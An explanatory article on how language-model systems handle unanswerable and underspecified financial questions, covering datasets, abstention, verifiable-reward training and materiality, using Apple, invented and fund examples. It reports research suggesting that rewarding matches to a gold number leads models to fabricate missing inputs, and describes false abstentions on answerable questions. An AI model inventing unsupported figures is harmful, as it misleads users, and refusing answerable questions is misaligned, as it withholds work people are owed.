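# Recognising unanswerable and underspecified financial questions, and declining to compute

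## Financial questions, gold answers and refusals

Financial question answering means answering questions about a company from its accounts, usually with a number. Analysts and auditors do it by hand, and developers now also build systems for it on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Most questions have one correct number. Some have none because the accounts lack a figure that the calculation needs, and some have several because the wording fits more than one calculation. It is easy to mistake one kind of question for another.

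Companies listed in the United States file a quarterly report called a Form 10-Q. These lines come from the income statement in Apple's *Q1 2026 Form 10-Q*:

| Three months to December 27, 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net sales, Products | 113,743 |
| Net sales, Services | 30,013 |
| Total net sales | 143,756 |
| Cost of sales, Products | 67,478 |
| Cost of sales, Services | 7,047 |
| Total cost of sales | 74,525 |
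| Gross margin | 69,231 |
| Total operating expenses | 18,379 |
| Operating income | 50,852 |

Suppose a user asks for the gross margin on Services, as a percentage of sales. Gross margin is sales minus the direct cost of what the company sold. Services brought in 30,013 and cost 7,047, which leaves 22,966, or 76.5% of sales.

Now suppose the user asks for the operating margin on Services instead of the gross margin. Operating margin also subtracts operating costs (research, selling, administration), which Apple's statement gives only for the company as a whole. The table doesn't show how much of the 18,379 belongs to Services. Splitting it in proportion to sales gives a margin of 63.7%, splitting it in proportion to gross margin gives 56.2%, and charging all of it to Services gives 15.3%. A careless reader might report the company-wide figure, 35.4%. All four numbers come from correct arithmetic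 on real figures, but the table gives no basis for calling any of them the operating margin on Services.

### What the system receives and returns

The input to a financial question-answering system is normally a table, the text around it in the report, and a question. The output is a number, sometimes with the calculation behind it.

*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard dataset for the task, which contains 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about the earnings reports of large American companies. For each question, the writer also composed a program of at most five steps, chosen from ten permitted operations such as add, divide and table-average. Running the program yields the gold answer, the single reference answer that the dataset stores.

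One of their examples uses a page from Garmin's annual report. The question is how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, "considering the weighted average fair value of options". The text gives the total fair value of the shares that vested in each year (9,413 and 8,249), and the table gives the average fair value of an option granted in each year ($20.01 and $9.48). The program divides the total by the average for each year and subtracts to get about −400. The dataset format allows only one number as the answer, but an accountant could object that options vesting in 2006 mostly came from earlier grants at earlier values, so the division gives a loose estimate at best.

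Most FinQA programs are shorter than that. About 59% have a single step, and division is the most common operation because financial analysis relies heavily on ratios. Much of the work is therefore finding the right figures. Chen and colleagues score systems on execution accuracy and program accuracy. Execution accuracy measures how often the final number matches the gold answer, and program accuracy measures how often the steps are mathematically equivalent to the gold steps. They warn that execution accuracy overstates a system's performance, because a wrong method sometimes produces the right number.

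Two other datasets appear alongside FinQA in most of this literature. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions whose answers may be phrases or counts as well as calculations. A numerical answer must have the right scale (thousand, million, percent), which a report often states only in a table header. *ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns FinQA material into 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions, where a later question such as "and what was that sum in 2009?" makes sense only given the earlier ones.

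Two outside professionals who answered 200 sampled FinQA questions matched the gold number 91% of the time on average, and the best system of 2021 scored 65%. More recently, *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) reported 72.1% on FinQA, 88.9% on TAT-QA and 80.2% on ConvFinQA for one of its trained models. Some of the professionals' 9% of mismatches must be plain errors, but because each question has only one stored answer, the score doesn't distinguish errors from answers based on a different, sensible reading of the question.

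### A missing input, an open wording, or a hard question

The question about operating margin on Services is unanswerable, meaning that nobody can find the answer in the supplied material or derive it from that material. Whether a question is answerable depends on both the question and the material. Apple's finance department may well have the figure, and the same question would be answerable if a user attached the right internal schedule.

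An underspecified question, by contrast, has a defensible answer for each reading, meaning each way of filling in what the question leaves open. Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* shows results for the three months and the nine months to June 27, 2026, each beside the same period a year earlier. If a user asks how much Services sales grew, the answer is 12.1% using the three-month columns and 14.1% using the nine-month columns. The table has all the data needed, but the user hasn't specified the period.

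*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should decline, makes much the same distinction. It uses "underspecified context" for material that lacks a key detail and "underspecified intent" for cases where it is unclear what the user meant. Its opening example is a medical question about a dose of 5 mg per kilogram for a dog, which would be trivial to calculate but has no answer because the dog's weight isn't given.

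Other questions are answerable but hard. The Garmin question has a stored answer and all its inputs are on the page, but a model may pick the wrong row or divide the wrong way round. The remedy is a better model, a calculator or another attempt. Asking the user for more information would waste their time.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell a flawed question from one that is too hard for them. They gave 18 models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, none of them specifically financial, and let each model answer, declare the question uncertain, or say the problem was beyond it. Many models were fairly good at spotting flawed questions but much worse at recognising their own limits. In the most striking case, a large Qwen3 model on reasoning problems, the version that reasons at length before answering was about as accurate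 as the plain version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored zero for recognising its own limits, against 84.8 for the plain version. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning leads a model to assume that a solution must exist, so when it fails, it tends to attribute the failure to the question.

When a model reports that a financial figure is missing, it may have failed to find a figure that is there. Its reply is then a false abstention, a refusal to answer a question that the material could have settled. Counting refusals only on unanswerable questions would never reveal this error.

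Ren and colleagues classed questions that need a web search as answerable, even though they withheld the search, because a unique answer exists somewhere. For filings, a more useful test is whether the supplied pages support an answer. If they don't, fetching another document may be a good next step, but computing an answer from the supplied pages is not.

### Abstaining, asking, and stating an assumption

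Abstaining means declining to give a number, preferably while saying what is missing, which is much more useful than only saying "I don't know". A good abstention on the Services question would explain that the statement does not divide operating expenses between Products and Services, and could add that the gross margin is available, at 76.5%.

Asking the user to clarify works well for the growth question, since a short reply such as "just the quarter" can settle it. It can also work when an input is missing, if the user is likely to have it. However, asking adds a turn to the conversation, and some systems run in batches with nobody there to reply.

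The remaining honest option is to answer and state the assumption, as in "Services sales grew 12.1%, taking the latest quarter, or 14.1% over nine months." This is often the best reply to an underspecified question, because the material supports every figure in it. It is a weaker reply to an unanswerable question. "63.7%, assuming that operating expenses follow sales" states its assumption openly, but the filing doesn't support that assumption, and the number is misleading if somebody copies it into a spreadsheet without the caveat.

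Without their caveats, both answers fail. The 63.7% is a fabricated number that the material does not support. The 14.1% is correct for the nine months, but it is a silent reading because the user cannot tell that it covers that period.

Researchers count these replies differently. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a response that communicates uncertainty or caveats as an abstention, even if it answers part of the question. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where a model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. A high abstention rate under a broad definition may therefore include many replies that still give the user an unsupported number.

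The word "refusal" also causes confusion because it covers declining harmful requests as well as declining for lack of evidence. Wen and colleagues give three grounds for abstaining: the query cannot be answered, the model does not know enough, or answering would conflict with human values, for instance by helping someone do harm. Only the first two concern evidence. A request for an operating margin is harmless, so a model that reliably declines dangerous requests may still invent the figure.

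The Tülu 3 family of open language models gives some reason to think that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to abstain when a question can't be answered. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.5% on six safety tests. These mainly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and some also check whether it still helps with innocent requests that resemble them. Kirichenko and colleagues examined checkpoints from the same family and found that the training that follows basic text prediction had done little to improve abstention on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail.

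### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. For open-ended writing, developers usually train a second model to imitate human preferences, and its scores are noisy. When the correct answer is already on file, a program can compare the model's answer with it. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the experiments in *Tulu 3*, using this comparison alone worked better than combining it with a preference model's scores.

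Numerical answers suit this method well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a checker in fewer than twenty lines of code. It looks for a boxed answer or for text after the words "final answer", compares it with the gold answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. No one has to read the reasoning, and the checker can mark millions of attempts with very little compute. FinQA already has a gold number for every question, so it can serve for training as readily as for testing.

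Even so, exact matching can reject correct answers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, a 7-billion-parameter financial model, show that a correct answer of 13.12% fails to match a stored 13.1%, and "$46.18 billion" fails to match 46184055450.1. In training, they had another language model judge whether the model's answer agreed with the stored one, and gave a reward of 1 if it did and 0 if not. *DianJin-R1* (2025) used exact matching, which is safer there because its reinforcement learning stage drew on multiple-choice questions. Both projects used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average.

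Answer length is a further difficulty. In *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*, a limit of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) brought in more varied questions than a limit of 16 but gave a lower average score, 73.1% against 74.6%, because the checker had trouble judging the longer answers. This matters for abstention because a gold number takes only a few tokens, while properly explaining why the Services operating margin cannot be computed takes a sentence or two, and compact checkers judge answers of that length poorly.

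A checker can only reward answers that match a stored answer. Liu and colleagues restricted this stage of training to objective questions with a stored solution, which is reasonable if the aim is to teach calculation, but abstaining on such questions never earns the accuracy reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scheme that goes further and scores a missing or unreadable answer below a wrong one.

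There is reason to suspect that rewarding a model for matching the gold number teaches it to fabricate a number when it should abstain or ask. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, filter out questions with missing context partly because they expect training on them to teach a model to hallucinate the missing premise. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the verifiable-reward stage of Tülu 3's training lowered abstention. *RealFin* (2026), which tests models on finance questions that omit necessary information, reports that general-purpose models tend to pick an answer even when the question gives no clear basis for one.

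However, one result from the same tests counts against the idea that a reward for the right answer must always produce a model that computes an answer even when information is missing. On tax questions that omitted a comparable market price, Fin-R1 identified the missing price and declined to choose any of the listed options, although its developers had rewarded it with 1 for matching the stored answer and 0 for everything else. The result may not carry over to free calculation, because the model had a "none of the above" option, which a user asking for a margin does not normally provide.

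## Deciding whether a question has one answer

Fin-R1 could decline the tax question because it detected that a price was missing. People who write test questions for such a system or mark its answers have to make the same check by hand. The check works best in a fixed order, because a reader faced with a page of figures is tempted to start calculating before working out what the question asks for.

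1. Name the quantity that the question asks for.
2. Write its formula.
3. List the inputs to the formula.
4. Find each input in the material, or derive it.
5. Check that the inputs agree in period, entity, unit and accounting basis.
6. List the readings that are still open.
7. Compute the answer under each reading.
8. See whether the difference between the answers matters.

If step 4 leaves a gap that nobody can fill, the question is unanswerable. If step 7 produces several answers that differ enough to matter, the question is underspecified. Any other question has one answer, and the system should compute it.

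The company in this table is invented. FY stands for financial year, Q for quarter, and a dash means the table has no figure.

| Invented company, $ million | FY2024 | First nine months of FY2025 | FY2025 | Q1 FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 480 | 400 | 540 | 150 |
| Operating income | – | – | 81 | – |
| Largest segment: revenue | – | – | 360 | – |
| Largest segment: operating income | – | – | 72 | – |

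Revenue growth in FY2025 passes every step. The formula is this year's revenue divided by last year's, minus one. Both inputs are in the table and cover the whole company for a full year, so the answer is 540 / 480 − 1 = 12.5%.

### Finding or deriving the inputs

Now suppose the user asks for interest cover, which lenders use to judge whether a borrower can afford its debt. The formula is operating income divided by interest expense. Operating income is 81, but the table doesn't give interest expense or any figures from which to calculate it. Some analysts use a profit figure with depreciation added back, but every version divides by interest, so none can be calculated from this table.

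A quick way to confirm a gap like this is to try two different values in it. With interest of 9 the cover is 9.0 times, and with interest of 27 it is 3.0 times. Both interest figures fit everything else in the table, but a lender would treat the company very differently depending on which was true. The table therefore doesn't determine the answer, and the right reply is that interest expense for FY2025 is missing.

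*RealFin* uses a formal version of the same test to build its questions. A complete exam question has premises that together imply one conclusion. The annotators remove one or more premises, then check that the remaining ones still describe at least one coherent situation, which rules out questions that contradict themselves. The remaining premises must also fit at least two situations with different conclusions.

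Some inputs that look missing can be calculated from other figures. The invented table has no column for Q4 FY2025, but revenue was 540 for the full year and 400 for the first nine months, so fourth-quarter revenue was 140. Replying "the table does not give fourth-quarter revenue" would be a false abstention. The subtraction depends on step 5, because if the company had restated its earlier quarters when it published the annual figure, 540 and 400 would no longer be on the same basis and the difference would be wrong.

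In the *FAITH* benchmark (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a model must use the tables in a company's annual report to restore a number hidden in the report's text. The number counts as answerable if a reader can find it directly in a table, calculate it, or infer it by deeper reasoning over several entries. Otherwise it is unanswerable. A reader can find revenue for FY2025 directly and calculate Q4 revenue, but cannot get interest expense in any of the three ways.

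Inferring a number from several entries requires judgement. One of the hidden numbers was the price a fund paid for a 90% stake in a venture, which then bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. No table states the price of the stake, but one gives the reporting company's ownership of the centre, 18.1%, and its share of the mortgage, $7.2 million. Dividing the mortgage share by the ownership percentage gives a total mortgage of about $39.8 million. That leaves about $22.3 million for the venture's owners to pay, and 90% of it is about $20.1 million. The figure in the annual report was $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and took 90% of the whole purchase price, which gave $55.9 million.

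The inference works if the mortgage in the table financed the purchase and the owners paid all the rest. A careful reply would state both assumptions, though a strict reader might still call the question unanswerable. The line between inferring an input and inventing one is not perfectly sharp. Still, this inference is better than splitting Apple's operating expenses in proportion to sales, because the ownership share and the mortgage are facts about this shopping centre.

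Finance experts applied the test to 1,124 numbers from the annual reports of nine companies. They judged 300 answerable from the tables and 824 unanswerable. The second count includes non-financial numbers such as phone numbers, so it overstates how often a financial figure can't be derived from the tables. It still suggests that much of what a company writes about its results can't be derived from them. Of the 300 answerable numbers, 212 needed only a lookup, 58 a calculation on one measure across periods or categories, and 22 a calculation on two measures. The other 8 were as involved as Mohawk Commons.

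Zhang and colleagues also had three language models apply the test to the same numbers. The models agreed unanimously on 914 and matched the experts on 902 of those. They split two to one on the other 210. For the main benchmark, the researchers kept only numbers that all three models labelled answerable, and they accept that this probably removed some of the hardest cases. Somebody building a test set from company filings could use the same three-model vote for a first pass, but should send cases where the models disagree to a person, because a system most needs testing on borderline questions.

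### Figures that do not match

A reader can find every input and still get a meaningless answer. Suppose revenue was 150 in Q1 FY2026 and the user asks how much it grew. The nearest figure for comparison is 540 for all of FY2025, which gives 150 / 540 − 1 = −72.2%. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation compares three months with twelve.

A common fix is to annualise the quarter by multiplying it by four, which gives 600, or growth of 11.1% over FY2025. Both figures then represent a full year, but the method assumes that the other three quarters will be like the first. The table offers a little support for this, since scaling up the first nine months of FY2025 in the same way gives 533, close to the actual 540. But that is only one year of evidence, and many companies are seasonal. Apple's first quarter, for example, ends in late December and includes the Christmas season, so multiplying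 it by four would overstate the year. If a system reports the 11.1% at all, it should state that the figure assumes no seasonality.

Growth in a quarter normally means growth over the same quarter a year earlier. The table includes Q1 FY2025 revenue in the 400 for the first nine months but doesn't list it separately. If it was 120, revenue has since grown by 25.0%, but if it was 160, revenue has fallen by 6.3%. Both values leave a reasonable amount for the next two quarters, so the question has no answer on that reading.

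The question does have an answer if the user wants growth over the previous quarter, because Q4 FY2025 was 140 and 150 / 140 − 1 is 7.1%. A question can be unanswerable under one reading and easy under another, so steps 4 and 5 apply to each reading separately. The best reply here explains that year-on-year growth needs revenue for Q1 FY2025, offers the 7.1% labelled as quarter-on-quarter growth, and mentions that comparing neighbouring quarters doesn't remove seasonal effects.

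The figures in a calculation can also belong to different entities. Dividing the segment's operating income of 72 by the company's revenue of 540 gives 13.3%, which is neither the segment's margin nor the company's. This error is easy to make when the segment's profit and the company's sales are in adjacent rows.

Units need checking too. Zhang and colleagues found that models often picked the right figure but left out the scale, giving $150 where the answer was $150 million. For one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, correcting this error alone would have raised accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

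### Listing the readings

Two readings of the operating margin question pass the first five steps. The whole company's margin is 81 / 540, or 15.0%, and the largest segment's is 72 / 360, or 20.0%. Both are correct operating margins for FY2025 and differ only in the entity.

The hard part of step 6 is noticing that a second reading exists. In *FinInteract*, a set of 173 ambiguous questions about company filings, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a question and a passage and asked them to record the answer. Each question had two defensible answers, but the annotators reported noticing a second one less than 8% of the time. A checklist helps, and published research offers three useful ones.

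Wang and colleagues sort their questions into five categories. Temporal scope covers the choice of period, such as the third quarter or the full year. Metric definition covers the choice of measure, such as net income under US accounting standards (GAAP) or an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs. Entity scope covers the choice between a segment and the consolidated total, which combines the parent company and its subsidiaries. Filing vintage covers the choice between an original report and an amended one. Recognition policy covers when and how a company counts revenue or costs, such as whether it records revenue all at once or gradually.

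*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that investors ask about Indian mutual funds and lists fourteen dimensions of them in four groups. The groups cover what the question refers to, how to measure it, what to judge it against, and the context in which the answer must hold, including facts about the investor such as tax status.

*RealFin* classifies the conditions that its annotators removed from complete exam questions. Initial assumptions are background facts such as the level of interest rates or expected inflation. Intermediate linking conditions are the rules that turn inputs into an answer, such as a valuation model or a depreciation method. Constraint-defining information covers the limits in a contract, such as the promises a borrower makes to a lender. Standard-selection cues indicate which accounting rules apply, such as GAAP or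 the international standards (IFRS).

The three lists overlap only in part:

| What the question leaves open | Wang and colleagues | Yadav and colleagues | *RealFin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose figure it is | Entity scope | Entity; plan and option | – |
| Unit | – | Unit and scale | – |
| Period | Temporal scope | Horizon and as-of date | – |
| Measure or method | Metric definition | Metric; lump sum or monthly investing; before or after charges and tax | Intermediate linking conditions |
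| Accounting or other standard | Recognition policy | – | Standard-selection cues |
| Version of the data or rules | Filing vintage | Data and rule vintage | – |
| What to judge against | – | Comparator; objective; risk measure | – |
| The user's situation | – | Jurisdiction; tax status and regime | – |
| Economic background | – | Market regime | Initial assumptions |
| Terms of a contract | – | – | Constraint-defining information |

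The gaps in each list come from the kind of question it was written for. A list made for filings can leave out the user because a company's revenue is the same whoever asks, but one made for investors has to include the user because the tax on selling a fund depends on the seller. A question such as "what is this company worth?" needs a valuation model and a discount rate, and only the exam-based list has an obvious place for the missing model. The five categories are the natural starting point for a system that answers questions about accounts. The unit is worth adding, and so is the comparator if users ask whether a result is good or bad.

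None of the lists shows how often real users leave each thing open. Yadav and colleagues compiled theirs from regulations and practice and say they did not measure frequency. Of the 173 filing questions, 94 depend on entity scope, 63 on metric definition, 9 on recognition policy, 7 on temporal scope and none on filing vintage. These counts do not show that users rarely leave the period open, because all 173 questions come from annual reports, and the choice between three months and nine months arises in quarterly ones. A language model wrote the questions, so the counts also partly reflect which kinds were easy for it to generate.

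Wang and colleagues also describe a short form of the checklist for everyday use. Before answering, the system marks entity, period, metric, basis and vintage as either resolved or unknown. For the operating margin question, the period is resolved because the table has operating income for only one year. The metric, basis and vintage are resolved because nothing suggests an adjusted measure, a second accounting basis or an amended filing, so only the entity is unknown.

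A list of readings need not include every number that somebody could calculate. Yadav and colleagues ask what the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund are, and compute five defensible answers from public price records up to September 30, 2026. An investor can buy the fund through a distributor (the Regular plan) or directly (the Direct plan). The two plans hold the same portfolio, but the Regular plan's fees include the distributor's commission. Over three years, the Regular plan returned 13.97% a year and the Direct plan 14.72%. The Regular plan also has an option that pays out cash along the way, and its investors earned 15.12% a year on the money they had in the fund. Over five years, a single investment in the Direct plan returned 15.67% a year, and a fixed monthly investment returned 13.66%.

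A sixth number, 3.62%, comes from tracking the unit price of the option that pays out cash. The unit price falls with every payment, so the calculation leaves out the money that investors received. No investor had that return, so it is a misreading, as −72.2% is for the growth question. An alternative belongs on the list only if a competent person could intend to ask for it.

### Whether the difference matters

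Nearly every financial question leaves something open, so a system that flagged every open dimension would be too tiresome to use. Under Yadav and colleagues' materiality rule, only material dimensions need settling. Accountants call a difference material when it is large enough to affect a decision. In this rule, a dimension is material if changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance.

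The study's tolerance for fund returns is 5% of the reference answer, with a minimum of half a percentage point. Applied to the invented company's margin of 15.0%, that gives a tolerance of 0.75 points. The segment's margin is 5 points higher, so it matters whether the question is about the company or the segment. If the segment's margin had been 15.3%, the wording would have been just as ambiguous, but the difference would have been within the tolerance and nobody would have needed to mention it. The same is true of one of the ten funds in the study, whose return is about the same whether the investor paid in monthly or all at once.

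The number of readings is a poor substitute for this test. Wang and colleagues score the difficulty of a question by the base-2 logarithm of the number of plausible readings, so two readings score 1 bit and four score 2 bits. Their typical question scores 2 bits, and the most ambiguous ones have about twelve readings. The score helps predict how many clarifying questions a system may need, but the margin question scores 1 bit whether the second margin is 20.0% or 15.3%.

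In the HDFC example, whether the choice of plan is material depends on the tolerance. The two plans' returns differ by 0.75 points, just over the 0.74 points that a 5% tolerance allows around the Direct figure. At 6%, the difference would not be material. Yet over three years it comes to about 29,300 rupees (roughly $340) on an investment of 1 million rupees, which most investors would want to know about. Differences look small as annual rates because they compound. Yadav and colleagues knew the margin was narrow, and they marked answers on this point by the plan they named instead of by the number.

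A fixed percentage is also the wrong test when the user will compare the answer with a threshold. Suppose a loan agreement requires an operating margin of at least 15%, and two readings give 14.8% and 15.2%. The difference is well inside the tolerance, but only the first reading puts the company in breach. The rule could cover this by also treating a dimension as material if changing it changes the conclusion. The same applies to yes-or-no questions. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* gives an illustrative case in which a category of funds returned 8.2%, beating an index that tracks only share prices (7.6%) but trailing the version that also counts dividends (8.9%).

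Materiality also helps when a question doesn't name a standard. *RealFin* includes a question about what an auditor must do after discovering fraud, and treats it as incomplete because it doesn't name the auditing standard. The omission matters only if the possible standards require different things. Answering the question under each standard, as in step 7, shows whether they do.

### Choosing the reply

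Once the readings and their answers are on the table, Yadav and colleagues put the possible responses in order:

1. If the system knows the relevant facts about the user, it answers on that basis.
2. If it doesn't, it answers, states the basis it used and names the material alternatives.
3. It asks only when it has no basis for an answer.
4. It declines when the data cannot answer the question.

If a fund platform's records show that a customer holds the Direct plan, it should answer 14.72% and name the plan. A general assistant that has no information about the user should give both plans' returns with labels. Asking which plan the user holds would make them do some work before learning anything, and many investors wouldn't know. Declining is appropriate in cases like interest cover.

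When the answer depends on the investor, they add three steps: collect the facts, apply the rule to them, and check that the rule is still in force. One of their cases shows how skipping a step changes the answer. An Indian resident sells units in a share-based fund at a gain of 266,118 rupees and wants to know the tax. The rate is 12.5% on gains above a yearly exemption of 125,000 rupees, plus a levy of 4% on the tax. This investor has already used 60,000 of the exemption on other shares, which leaves 65,000. The tax is therefore (266,118 − 65,000) × 12.5% × 1.04, or 26,145 rupees. A system that doesn't look up the earlier gains gets 18,345. A system that has the facts but uses the rate and exemption from before July 2024 gets 23,516.

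If the system can't see the investor's records, it can't list the alternatives, because the earlier gains could be any amount. It is then reasonable to ask for that amount, and the same reply can say that the tax must lie between 18,345 rupees, if none of the exemption has been used, and 34,595, if all of it has. The system can often give a range like this when one input is missing but has known limits. Interest expense on the invented company's debt has no such limits, so a range for interest cover would be too wide to be useful.

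Wang and colleagues favour asking earlier. They hold that a capable system should recognise an ambiguous question and ask the user what they meant, and their benchmark marks an answer correct only if it matches the reading the user had in mind. Their example is Meta's operating income for 2023, which was $46.75 billion for the company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. The case for asking is stronger when there are many possible readings, because few users would want a reply with twelve labelled numbers, and asking about the entity or the period can rule out most of them at once.

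When a question has only two or three readings, though, listing the answer to each seems better than asking which one was meant. A reply that gives both of Meta's figures with labels is about as long as a clarifying question and is useful immediately. For the invented company's margin, the reply "15.0% for the company as a whole and 20.0% for its largest segment" likewise makes a clarifying question unnecessary.

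### When a convention settles the question

People leave most details out of their questions and rely on shared conventions to fill them in. A user who asks for a company's revenue nearly always means consolidated revenue, and in a conversation about annual results probably means the latest full year. A system may rely on such a convention when any other reading would surprise both the user and an accountant. It should still label the figure in a few words, so that the rare user who meant something else can notice.

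Wang and colleagues give two answers to "What were General Electric's revenues?", $67.95 billion in total and $26.79 billion if one counts only revenue recognised at a single point in time. The second figure is real, but hardly anyone who asks the question wants it, so a model that answered $67.95 billion without asking which was meant would be right in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues concede that most of their nine questions on recognition policy are of this kind.

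The dataset's treatment of Meta is harder to defend. Each question has an "intended" reading and a "default" one, meant to be what a non-expert would assume. For Meta, the default is the segment's $62.87 billion. But the question asks for the operating income of Meta Platforms, and the filing gives the company's income from operations as $46.75 billion, so the ordinary convention supports the reading labelled "intended". Annotators did choose the default reading 66% of the time across the questions tested. That may show a shared convention, which should hold whatever the passage looks like, or it may show that people take whichever figure stands out in the passage in front of them.

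Operating income at Workday, a software company, grew by 126.8% under GAAP and by 26% on an adjusted basis, and no convention is strong enough to settle which figure a user wants. An accountant would take "operating income" to mean the GAAP figure, while an investor who follows the company's adjusted results might well mean the adjusted one. Because the gap is so large, a system should give both.

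Regulation sometimes creates a convention. Since 2018, India's securities regulator has required funds to measure themselves against indices that include dividends, which gives a system good grounds for using such an index when a user asks whether a fund "beat the Nifty", an index of fifty large Indian companies. The user may still be thinking of the version in the news, which leaves out dividends, so the reply should say which index it used. There is no comparable rule for choosing between the Direct and Regular plans, and the right plan is the one in the investor's records. Yadav and colleagues abandoned one of their planned tests after 6 of 148 items because a preliminary step had assumed a default plan.

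Context can override a convention. If the user has just asked about the invented company's largest segment and then asks "and the operating margin?", the answer is the segment's margin, 20.0%. At the start of a conversation, the same question would mean the company's margin, 15.0%. A convention also can't supply a missing figure. Even if analysts agree on how to define interest cover, nobody can calculate it without knowing how much interest the company paid.

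## What numeric-answer datasets leave out

The same eight steps work on a dataset. Anyone about to train or test a model on one should apply them to each question in a random sample before looking at its stored answer, because seeing a number makes almost any question look answerable. They should also check whether any stored answer means "cannot be determined", and whether anyone removed unanswerable or underspecified questions before release.

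Every gold answer in FinQA is the output of a short arithmetic program. The answer is therefore always a number, except for the 20 of 1,147 test questions that Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, count as yes-or-no questions. An annotator who found that a page lacked an input could not record that as the answer.

### Rereading four test sets

Finding ill-posed questions that have a numeric answer anyway is slower, because people have to read them. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) checked 1,330 questions from four public datasets in *FinanceReasoning*. CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA derive from FinQA and TAT-QA, while FinCode and FinanceMath contain exam-style finance problems. Two graduate students reviewed each question, and two qualified investment analysts settled disagreements.

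| Dataset | Questions | Answer corrected | Question reworded | Changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 113 (14.2%) |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 28 (9.7%) |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 7 (14.9%) |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 60 (30.0%) |
| All four | 1,330 | 95 | 113 | 208 (15.6%) |

The reviewers reworded a question if it lacked information or if its wording was unclear. The counts combine the two faults, so they don't show how many of the 113 questions were unanswerable and how many underspecified. A new audit should record them separately, since they often need different replies.

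A typical unclear question asked for the change in a company's total cost of revenue between 2018 and 2019. The cost fell from 51,896 to 48,881, a change of −3,015 or −5.81%. The stored answer is −5.81, so a model that answered −3,015 would have been marked wrong despite reading the question in a valid way. The reviewers changed "change" to "percentage change". They also found "the range of" ambiguous, because it could mean the two endpoints (70.18 to 81.05) or the distance between them (10.87).

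Some stored answers were wrong. One FinCode question asks for the yearly return on a bond that an investor buys at 89.45 and sells after four years. The old answer was 3.77%, and the corrected one is 8.71%. The old program calculated the interest payments from the purchase price instead of the bond's face value. It also doesn't produce the old answer, since running it as printed gives 1.99%. An auditor can catch this kind of mismatch without knowing finance, by running every stored program and comparing its output with the stored answer.

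The marking rules were loose as well. CodeFinQA, CodeTAT-QA and FinCode accepted any answer within 1% of the gold number, and FinanceMath ignored units and signs. A 1% tolerance seldom hides a difference that matters to a user, but ignoring the sign treats a 5.81% fall in costs the same as a 5.81% rise. Tang and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 0.2% and made units and signs count. With a tolerance that tight, the question also has to state the number of decimal places, because a return of 0.548% could reasonably be reported as 0.5%, which would be marked wrong.

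Scores rose after these changes, even though the marking was stricter. On CodeFinQA, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 went from 61.8% to 85.4%, and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 went from 60.9% to 87.4%. The 113 changed questions make up 14.2% of the set, so they explain at most 14.2 points of either increase. Most of the rest probably comes from the added instructions on units, signs and decimal places. If so, the original test marked many correct calculations wrong because they didn't match a format that the question never specified.

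### The debt that fell due in 2006

Tang and colleagues print one of the unsolvable CodeFinQA items in full. The question asks, in rather garbled English, for the total carrying value of long-term debt due in 2006, as of December 31, 2006. The company's report gives this schedule:

| Debt due in | $ thousand |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 253,907 |
| 2008 | 1,278 |
| 2009 | 654 |
| 2010 | 1,833,416 |
| 2011 | 338,501 |
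| Later years | 1,112,253 |
| Total | 3,540,009 |

The schedule starts in 2007, so it has no figure for 2006. The gold answer, 9.562, is the 338,501 due in 2011 as a percentage of the 3,540,009 total. Where the reviewers corrected an answer, the appendix prints both the old and the new one. It prints only 9.562 for this item, so that was probably the original answer. A careful reading of the original question does not lead to it. A model that replied "the schedule starts in 2007" would have been right, but the marking program would have counted it as wrong.

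The reviewers kept the number and rewrote the question to ask for the value of long-term debt due in 2011, as of December 31, 2011, "as a percentage to three decimal places". The new wording is better but still flawed. The schedule shows the position at the end of 2006, five years before the date in the new wording, and the question doesn't specify what the percentage is of. "At December 31, 2006, what percentage of total cash obligations was due in 2011?" would have had one answer.

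The team also added 908 new questions, which GPT-4o drafted and experts checked for ambiguity. Experts can still miss ambiguity once they have an answer in front of them, and at least one ambiguous question seems to have survived. In it, an employee called Jane has a plan that gives her a 15% discount on her company's shares. She buys 200 shares "at a purchase price of $40 per share" and sells them at $55. The task is to calculate her taxable income. The gold answer of $4,200 is based on a price of $34, which is $40 less the discount. DeepSeek-R1 used $40 and answered $3,000. That is the more natural reading of what she paid, but Tang and colleagues present it as the model's error.

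The finished dataset deliberately includes only questions that come with all the information needed to answer them. Its makers leave for future work the question of when a model should ask for clarification. Leaving out incomplete questions makes the dataset a better test of calculation than the four originals, but it can't test abstention, because a model never has a reason to abstain.

### How common ill-posed questions are

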